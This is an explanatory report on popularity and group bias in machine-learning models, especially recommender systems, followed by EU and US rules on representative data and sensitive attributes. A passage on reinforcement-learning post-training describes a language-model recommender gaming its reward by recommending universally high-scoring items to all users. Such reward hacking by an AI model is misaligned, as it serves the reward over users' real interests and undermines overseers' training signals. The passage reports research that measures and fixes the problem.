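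Whether DRO lowers average accuracy can also depend on how the average weights each group. Sagawa and colleagues weighted groups by their share of the training data and found that DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0 to 93.5 per cent. Roder and Schweighofer counted every test image equally, in a set where each kind of bird is on land as often as on water, and found that DRO raised the average from 93.6 to 94.8 per cent. A developer using DRO would therefore see more mistakes if real use matched the training mix, but fewer if the backgrounds were more varied.

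A small drop in accuracy on a large group can add more errors than a large gain on a small group prevents. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a way of finding the rare Waterbirds images without group labels and giving them more weight. In a single run, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, while accuracy on the two large groups, which make up 95 per cent of the training images, fell by one to two points. At the training shares, that drop would add about 95 to 190 mistakes per 10,000 images, and a gain of 23.5 points in both rare groups would prevent about 118. Choosing the reweighted model means accepting that a mistake about a rare group matters at least as much as one about a common group, and possibly more.

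## Rebalancing popular items in recommendation models

Online shops and streaming services use recommender systems to choose what to show each customer. They train these systems on records of what people clicked on, bought or played, so a recommender system helps to produce its own training data, unlike a model trained on a bird dataset. In this field, "exposure" usually means how often a system shows an item to users, not how often the item appears in training data.

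### The feedback loop

Suppose songs A and B are equally good, and listeners click on either one 10 per cent of the times they see it. By chance, A starts with 60 clicks and B with 40. The recommender shows one song to each of 1,000 listeners, and its chance of picking a song is proportional to the square of that song's clicks. After each round, the service retrains the recommender on that round's clicks alone.

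| | A shown | B shown | A's clicks | B's clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | – | – | 60 | 40 |
| Round 1 | 692 | 308 | 69 | 31 |
| Round 2 | 832 | 168 | 83 | 17 |

A's share of clicks rises from 60 to 83 per cent, although listeners like B just as much. If the recommender had shown the songs in proportion to their clicks, A's share would have stayed at about 60 per cent. The loop therefore preserves an accidental lead, but widens it only if the recommender shows the leading song more often than its share of clicks. Real systems often do this because they show each user only the few items with the highest scores.

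Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, using records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening and retraining several kinds of recommender at intervals. The more often simulated users followed the recommendations, the more their choices tended to concentrate on popular items, though this varied between models and datasets. Each user's choices also became less varied over time with every model. The way users were simulated may have contributed to this, because when they ignored the recommender, 80 per cent of the options they considered were items popular overall or their own most frequent past choices.

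### Weighting clicks by the chance of being shown

The classic correction divides each click by the probability that the user saw the item, known as its propensity. After round 2, each of A's 83 clicks gets a weight of 1/0.832, or 1.2, and each of B's 17 gets 1/0.168, or about 6. Both songs then have about 100 weighted clicks, the number we would expect each to get if all 1,000 listeners had seen it.

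Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, apply the same idea to ratings. They estimate a model's average error over all *U* users and *I* items as

(1/(*U* × *I*)) Σ *δ*/*P*

where the sum covers only the ratings that users gave, *δ* is the model's error on a rating, and *P* is the probability of observing that rating. The estimate is right on average if every *P* is known and above zero.

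The weighted estimate can still be far from the true value in any one sample when *P* is tiny. Suppose the recommender shows song C to only 10 of the 1,000 listeners. On average, C would get one click, with a weight of 100. But it has a 35 per cent chance of getting none, which gives an estimate of zero, while two clicks give an estimate of 200. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) reduces this variation by capping the propensities. If a cap held C's weight at 20, the estimate would vary less, but C's expected total would be 20 instead of 100. Weighting cannot correct the estimate for a song that the recommender never shows.

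The service also has to estimate the probabilities, which is difficult because people find items through searches and friends as well as recommendations. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, describes this as an open problem in complex settings.

Schnabel and colleagues tested their method on Yahoo data, training on ratings of songs that users had chosen and testing on ratings of songs picked at random. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. In a similar test with coats, the error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093. The Yahoo weights were estimated using a small sample of the random ratings, which the unweighted model did not use. They also depended on how many stars a user gave, not on the song. The Yahoo test therefore shows that weighting can correct for people's habit of rating what they like, but provides little evidence about whether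 it can correct for the popularity of particular songs.

### Recommenders that write an item's code

Many recommenders now use a language model that generates a short code for the next item. To create the codes, software turns each item's description into a list of numbers and finds the closest of, say, 256 reference lists. The position of that reference list in the set becomes the first token. The software then subtracts the reference list from the item's list, finds the closest match to the remainder in a second set, and so on for three or more tokens. Similar items therefore tend to share their first tokens. An acoustic guitar might have the code 12-87-3 and an electric one 12-40-9.

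The model takes the codes of a customer's past purchases as input and generates the next code one token at a time. To produce several recommendations, it uses beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial codes at each step.

When several items share a token, their popularity adds up on that token. If three guitars that share a first token sold 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 times, that token is the right answer in 10,000 training examples. A token found only in the codes of rare items is nearly always a wrong answer, so training mostly lowers its probability. Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this gradient starvation in *Echoes in Filter Bubble* and argue that the resulting errors multiply along the code. If the model overstates the odds of the popular option by a factor of 1.5 at each of four tokens, it overstates the odds of the popular item about fivefold.

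A model that matches its data should give rare tokens low probabilities. Beam search, however, can exclude rare items even if those probabilities are right. In *ReSID*, Zou, Xing and colleagues (2026) tracked whether the items customers actually chose next stayed in a beam search that kept 20 partial codes. After two of the six tokens, the search had dropped 62.5 per cent of the rare ones. By the end, it had dropped 90.2 per cent of the rare items and 58.7 per cent of the popular ones.

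The resulting skew can be extreme. On Amazon data for musical instruments, Yin and colleagues found that LC-Rec, a recommender of this type, recommended the most popular fifth of items 24,212 times and all other items 560 times.

### Splitting over-popular tokens

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAB*, a study from Walmart, try to reduce this skew by changing the codes of a model that has already been trained. The method has five steps:

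1. For each token, add up the training interactions of all the items that contain it.
2. At each position in the code, select the most popular 10 per cent of tokens.
3. Split each of these into as many as three new tokens, depending on how far its popularity exceeds the average.
4. Divide its items among the new tokens, keeping similar items together and balancing their total interactions.
5. Train the model further on the new codes, with an extra loss term that keeps related tokens close together.

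Step 4 minimises

Σ *n*‖*r* − *μ*‖² + *λ* Σ (*P* − *P̄*)²

Items that share the next token in the code always move together. The first sum measures how far each group's average position *r* lies from the centre *μ* of its new token, weighted by the number of items *n*. The second measures how far each new token's popularity *P* is from the average. Suppose a token covers four groups with 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 interactions. Pairing the largest with the smallest, and the middle two with each other, gives two new tokens with 5,000 each. But if the two largest groups are both guitars, keeping them together gives 7,000 and 3,000. The setting *λ* determines how much similarity to give up for balance.

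The extra loss term in step 5 applies to sibling tokens, which are tokens that can follow the same earlier token. The model represents each token as a list of numbers *e*, and the term penalises the average of ‖*e* − *ē*‖², where *ē* is the siblings' mean. Training on a popular sibling shifts the mean, and the term pulls the rarely trained siblings towards it. A little-known guitar can then benefit from what the model learns about famous ones. When the researchers gave this term a weight above 0.2, accuracy dropped sharply, perhaps because the siblings became too alike to tell apart.

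CRAB rebalances the tokens but leaves the purchase records unchanged. A model that matched those records perfectly would give each item the same probability before and after the split. Any benefit must therefore come from making the codes easier to learn or to search.

The researchers tested CRAB on two datasets, Industrial and Office, using MiniOneRec, a recommender built on a language model with 500 million parameters. They compared CRAB with TIGER, an earlier generative recommender, and with three other corrections to MiniOneRec: reweighting, re-ranking, and D²LR, which uses propensity weights.

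The measure of bias comes from *Item-side Fairness of Large Language Model-based Recommendation System* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2024). It is each item group's share of recommendations minus its share of past interactions, so a model can score zero while recommending some groups more than others. The gap in the table is the difference in percentage points between the scores of the most over-recommended and most under-recommended groups. Accuracy is how often the top ten recommendations included the customer's real next choice.

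| | Accuracy, Industrial | Gap, Industrial | Accuracy, Office | Gap, Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniOneRec | 15.2% | 41.8 | 16.1% | 42.3 |
| TIGER | 13.2% | 42.3 | 13.7% | 42.7 |
| Reweighting | 12.6% | 36.7 | 13.1% | 38.6 |
| Re-ranking | 14.1% | 40.6 | 14.6% | 41.0 |
| D²LR | 14.7% | 41.0 | 15.3% | 41.4 |
| CRAB | 15.2% | 35.6 | 16.0% | 36.8 |

CRAB narrowed the gap the most and left accuracy almost unchanged, but about 85 per cent of it remained. It took 17 minutes of extra training on the Industrial data, compared with about three hours for reweighting. Splitting tokens in the middle of the code worked best, while splitting only the last tokens could reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues do not report what share of recommendations went to rare items, so the narrower gap does not show how much more often customers would see them.

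An outside test was less favourable to CRAB. Zou and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, rebuilt CRAB and TIGER on the same small model and checked whether the top 200 recommendations included the customer's next choice when that was a rare item. On Industrial, CRAB succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time and TIGER 4.6 per cent. On Alibaba's own data, CRAB succeeded 7.2 per cent of the time and TIGER 9.7 per cent. The researchers were promoting a rival method, and CRAB may work better with the larger model it was designed for.

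### Altering purchase histories

Yin and colleagues tested a correction similar to swapping the genders in sentences. They replaced some popular items in customers' histories with the most similar rare ones, then either added the altered histories to the training data or used them in place of the originals.

Their own method, Ghost, changes the codes so that each rare item has the whole code of the most similar popular item, plus extra tokens of its own. The two then compete at only one point. Training also penalises the model for assigning high probability to similar popular items when the right answer is rare. The table shows how often the top ten recommendations included the customer's next choice in the video-games data, where "rare" means outside the most popular fifth.

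| | All next choices | Rare next choices |
|---|---|---|
| LC-Rec, uncorrected | 9.4% | 2.4% |
| Altered histories added | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| Altered histories only | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Reweighting | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| Reweighting and re-ranking | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Ghost | 8.4% | 3.9% |

Every correction reduced overall accuracy. Using only the altered histories reduced it most, presumably because they included purchases that customers had not made. Ghost helped most with rare items, and on the instruments data it recommended them 9,400 times, compared with LC-Rec's 560. In the test by Zou and colleagues, Ghost also found far more rare items than CRAB did, with 16.1 per cent on Industrial.

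### Re-ranking after the model has answered

Re-ranking leaves the model alone and reorders its answers. In the version by Jiang and colleagues, a language model writes the title of a film or game, and software ranks real items by their distance *D* from that title. The software then replaces *D* with

*D* / (1 − *u*)^*α*

where *u* is positive for groups that the system has been over-recommending and negative for neglected ones, and *α* sets the strength. Over-recommended items thus move further away and fall down the list.

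Re-ranking reduced the average deviation from past shares from 5.9 to 1.8 points for the top five games on the Steam platform, but increased it from 2.9 to 3.5 points for the top five films in the MovieLens data. It also slightly worsened the first recommendation in both datasets. Reweighting the training examples improved the first recommendation in both but made the top five games more skewed. Neither method changed accuracy much.

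Re-ranking needs no retraining, but it can only reorder the items that beam search has kept. *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail* (2026) finds that rare items are at a disadvantage in both the search and the final ranking, and that correcting only one of these is ineffective.

Zou and colleagues' method, ReSID, corrects the search itself. It lowers the scores of popular partial codes, favours ones that suit the customer, and uses approximate matching to accept items whose codes differ from a finished code by up to three tokens. It found 21.2 per cent of the rare items that customers chose next on Industrial. In a separate test on Office, most of the benefit came from the approximate matching. Removing it reduced success with rare items by 66 per cent, whereas removing the popularity correction reduced it by only 9 per cent.

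A 12-day trial on an Alibaba advertising platform in July 2026 also tested ReSID with real customers. Compared with a system like TIGER, ReSID raised rare items' share of what customers saw by 4.0 per cent and advertising revenue by 1.3 per cent. In offline tests on the company's data, it had found nearly four times as many of the rare items that customers chose next as TIGER had. The smaller effect in the live trial is unsurprising, because the platform kept its other ways of finding items and its final ranking model.

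### Skews that do not come from the clicks

Rebalancing purchase records cannot remove preferences that a language model had before fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues deleted five genres, including comedy, from the fine-tuning data, but the model still occasionally recommended films from those genres, such as *The Mighty Ducks*. It must have learned about these films in pretraining.

Post-training can also narrow the range of items a model recommends. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, used reinforcement learning to reward a model for recommending items that an older recommender scored highly for the user. After this training, the number of different beauty products ranked first for at least one of 15,750 users fell from 1,317 to 837. For sports products, the number fell from 840 to 169. By comparison, the older recommender ranked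 3,407 different beauty products first.

Some items score well with almost everyone, so the model can earn a good reward by recommending them to all users. The researchers therefore subtracted each item's average score from its reward, so that the reward reflected only how much better or worse the item suited a particular user than the average user. The number of different items the model ranked first rose to 1,830 for beauty and 699 for sports. Accuracy fell from 8.4 to 8.1 per cent for beauty and rose from 4.2 to 4.3 per cent for sports. When the researchers rewarded the average score alone, the model ranked only 32 different beauty products first.

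It is unclear whether language models generally make recommenders more biased. On Steam, Jiang and colleagues found that their recommender based on a language model deviated more from past shares than an older system did. On MovieLens, it deviated more in the first recommendation but less in the top 20. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which recommenders based on language models were less biased than traditional ones.

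### Popular because it is good

All these corrections risk hiding items that are popular because people like them. The same argument supports chatbots' preference for well-known brands. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil*, found that more popular items had higher average ratings in many datasets, though in others the link was weak or reversed. They also found that many items got lower ratings at times when they had recently attracted more clicks, which the researchers attribute to people following the crowd instead of their own taste.

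They use this difference in timing to separate the two causes. Their model predicts a click from

tanh(*q* + *c*) × softplus(*m*)

where *q* is the item's quality, *c* is the pull of the crowd and *m* is how well the item suits the user. (Softplus is a function that keeps the match score positive.) Quality stays fixed, while *c* adds up past clicks and gives recent ones more weight. When making recommendations, the model sets *c* to zero, which keeps the effect of quality but removes that of the crowd.

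This works only if lasting popularity reflects quality. An item that a shop has promoted steadily for years would also appear to have a high *q*, and a phone that was excellent when new may no longer be. Lower ratings during a surge could mean that the item reached people it suited less, even if they chose it independently.

Ratings of randomly chosen items, like those in the Yahoo test, separate liking from popularity more directly, because the users did not choose what to rate. Most of the other tests count a recommendation as correct only if the customer chose that item next, and earlier recommendations may have influenced that choice. A method gets no credit for suggesting an excellent item that the customer never saw. Part of the measured drop in accuracy after a correction may therefore not mean worse recommendations for customers. To find out, a service would have to show people items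 that its existing system would have left out, and it could lose sales if those items are worse.

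## Laws on representative data and on collecting sensitive attributes

Developers who rebalance their data have mostly done so by choice. From December 2027, European Union law will require some developers to examine their training data for bias and correct what they find. The United States has no equivalent federal rule, but its government has set conditions for the AI it buys, and under those conditions, some corrections count as a form of bias.

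### What Article 10 requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products already subject to EU safety law under Annex I, such as medical devices. A tool that scores résumés or a classifier for chest scans would usually count as high-risk, but a chatbot that recommends hotels would not.

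The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text of the article, which requires the datasets for these systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for their purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used. They must also reflect the place and setting of use, so a scan classifier trained only on American patients might not qualify for hospitals in Poland. The Commission's summary on the same page leaves out "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", which makes the rule sound stricter than it is.

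The training data is therefore compared with the population that the system will serve, not with equal shares for each group or the make-up of the web. Article 10 gives no figure for how close the match must be.

Developers must also look for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. Under the article, this applies especially to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as a recommender that learns from clicks on its own recommendations.

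Representative data can still produce a biased model. Suppose 1 per cent of a hospital's patients belong to an ethnic minority. A representative set of 5,000 scans would include 50 from those patients, about as few as the images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset. Sampling those scans more often might improve the model but would make its training data less representative. Article 10 seems to allow this, because a developer can meet the requirements with a combination of datasets, such as a large representative one and a smaller balanced one.

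### Why checking for bias needs sensitive data

A developer can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5 per cent of 900 qualified majority applicants and 25 per cent of 100 qualified minority applicants. Without ethnicity records, the developer sees only an overall error rate of 7 per cent. The developer also needs these records to reweight the data by ethnic group, and to use most methods for raising accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

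Guessing ethnicity from names is a poor substitute for collecting it. For example, a tool might make errors on 25 per cent of 100 minority applicants and 5 per cent of 900 majority applicants. Software that guesses ethnicity correctly for 90 per cent of each group would label 180 people as minority applicants, half of them wrongly. If the software's wrong guesses are unrelated to the tool's errors, the error rates would appear to be 15 per cent for the minority and 5.2 per cent for the majority, so a gap of 20 points would look like one of about 10.

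The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. These include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, as listed in *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Gender, age and income are personal data but are not on the list. A developer can therefore compare results for men and women more easily than for ethnic groups. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) treats the problem as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

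### The exception and how the Omnibus widened it

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act contained an exception that let providers of high-risk systems, meaning those who develop them or put them on the market, use special-category data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with a wider exception in a new Article 4a.

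| | Could use sensitive data under the original exception | Can use it under Article 4a | Article 10 will require them to check training data for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organisations using high-risk systems | No | Yes | No |
| Providers and users of other AI | No | Yes | No |

The final text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, sets six conditions for everyone who relies on the exception:

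- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the data have up-to-date security and privacy protection.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
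- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Some of these conditions could make corrections harder to check. An outside researcher could not receive the data to repeat a test. Bias can also return after a correction, as it did when Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained balanced models further on unbalanced data. By then, the developer may have deleted the ethnicity records. Synthetic data does not always remove the need for sensitive records. Moroianu and colleagues' X-ray generator could produce images of Asian patients because it was trained on real X-rays labelled by race.

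The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official name of the Omnibus, justifies the wider exception because bias can also come from the organisations that use a system, or arise in systems that aren't high-risk. It gives the example of a biased tool for scoring public permit applications, which may leave some groups unable to get a public service.

In January 2026, two EU data protection bodies recommended that processing under this exception remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, the National Law Review reports. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" test for every group in the table. But the digital rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the law weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data.

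It is also unclear how much the exception will achieve. The European Parliament's *Algorithmic discrimination under the AI Act and the GDPR* (2025) called the relationship between the two laws an open question, though it discussed the original version of the exception. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that having data on ethnicity does not guarantee that a developer can remove the discrimination. The results for reweighting and balancing support this.

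### The duties start later than the permission

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 10. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The new exception already applies, so that developers can prepare.

Many older systems will be exempt. A hiring tool already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged tool from 2027 indefinitely, even if its developer never checked the training data under Article 10. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

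### Collecting labels by consent

Another way to obtain sensitive data is to ask people for it. Sony AI did this for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. It contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants agreed to the use of their pictures, received payment and could later withdraw. They reported their own pronouns and ancestry, whereas software guessed these from faces for many of the image collections in earlier studies.

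The researchers used FHIBE to test existing vision models. Some were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, and the researchers used the detailed labels to link part of this difference to the greater variety of their hairstyles. This is more useful to a developer than a gap between two averages, because adding more pictures of women with similar hair would balance the number of pictures without correcting the cause.

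They also found stereotypes in a model that answers questions about pictures. Even a neutral question about a person's job sometimes produced a demeaning answer, such as one linking the person to crime. When asked what crime someone had committed, the model gave insulting answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

FHIBE is far too small to train such models from scratch. Google's WebLI collection has about a million images for every one in FHIBE. For FHIBE to make up even 1 per cent of a training run of 10 billion images, each picture would have to appear nearly 10,000 times, and the model would probably memorise the faces. FHIBE could be large enough to retrain a model's last layer, which takes far fewer images, but a developer who trained on it could no longer use it as an independent test.

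FHIBE has limits even as a test. It averages about 24 people per country, and in a sample that small, a measured accuracy near 50 per cent could be off by 20 points. The people who volunteered for it may also differ from those a particular system will serve. A hospital or employer would still need its own data to meet Article 10.

### Brands, countries and the Digital Services Act

Article 10 of the AI Act protects people rather than products or places. It requires a high-risk system's data to suit the geographical setting where the system is used, but it does not entitle countries or companies to a fair share of a chatbot's answers. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules under the Act. Their providers must publish a summary of the training content but don't have to make that content representative.

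Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, could apply to some of these skews. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to consumer protection, non-discrimination, media pluralism and public debate. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot with that status. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

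The case for applying these duties is strongest for political answers. If a chatbot describes a government more favourably in one language because of state media, that could affect public debate. Brand preferences are harder to fit into the law's categories. The law does not list a small company's lost sales as a systemic risk. A regulator might treat brand preferences as a consumer protection problem if they led many people to worse or more expensive products, but most of the brand studies did not measure whether they did.

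The designation may also leave out answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users. Monaco and colleagues found that chatbots favoured popular brands about equally with and without search. The law could therefore cover this preference only when ChatGPT searches the web.

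If an AI system is a very large search engine or part of one, the Omnibus makes the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point for scrutiny under the AI Act too. The company does that assessment itself, but independent auditors and the Commission then examine it. Whether OpenAI identifies brands or countries as a risk will partly determine how much attention they receive.

### The American order on "woke AI"

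President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

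The order's definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, discriminating by race or sex, and "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, which matches the errors that led Google to suspend Gemini's images of people. The order treats a model as neutral if it answers accurately and its developer does not alter its answers to promote a social goal.

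The European rules require developers of high-risk systems to check whether uncorrected data disadvantage some people, and to act on any disadvantage they find. The rules don't define a neutral output, but under them, leaving the data alone isn't neutral if the result is illegal discrimination.

These two views agree in some cases. Neither justifies showing Nazi soldiers as Black in a historical picture, and both oppose discrimination by race or sex. Rebalancing scans so that a classifier misses fewer diseases in a minority group is hard to describe as ideological, because it also makes the classifier's answers more accurate for that group.

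They are more likely to conflict when the request has no single correct answer. Stable Diffusion, for example, drew only 10 per cent of engineers as women. A supporter of the order could object that a developer who secretly raised that to 50 per cent would be imposing a view of how the profession should look. Someone who favours correction could reply that the 10 per cent also results from the developer's choices about data, captions and settings. The order gives no reference distribution that would settle this. Its neutrality principle also prohibits only intentional judgments, so a skew that the developer never noticed could pass. Article 10 would not settle it either, because an ordinary image generator is not a high-risk system.

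### What federal buyers now ask for

The White House budget office put the order into practice in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to add the two principles to new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. His wording of the neutrality principle leaves out "such as DEI".

Every seller of a language model must supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, training details and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. They may ask about changes made to comply with another government's rules, which could include corrections made for the EU. The government's guidance does not require sellers to count how often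 groups appear in the training data. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, has since softened the language. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that technology companies had objected to the "unbiased AI principles" in its draft contract clause. The version that took effect on 19 October 2026 mostly drops that term, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. The government may still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend its use at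 any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in the model's output.

The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that formal rulemaking must still follow. The Pentagon has kept the original principles and issued contract templates for both on 20 October 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, although departments can adapt the wording. Unless its director extends it, the budget office's guidance expires on 11 December 2027, nine days after the EU's first high-risk duties begin.
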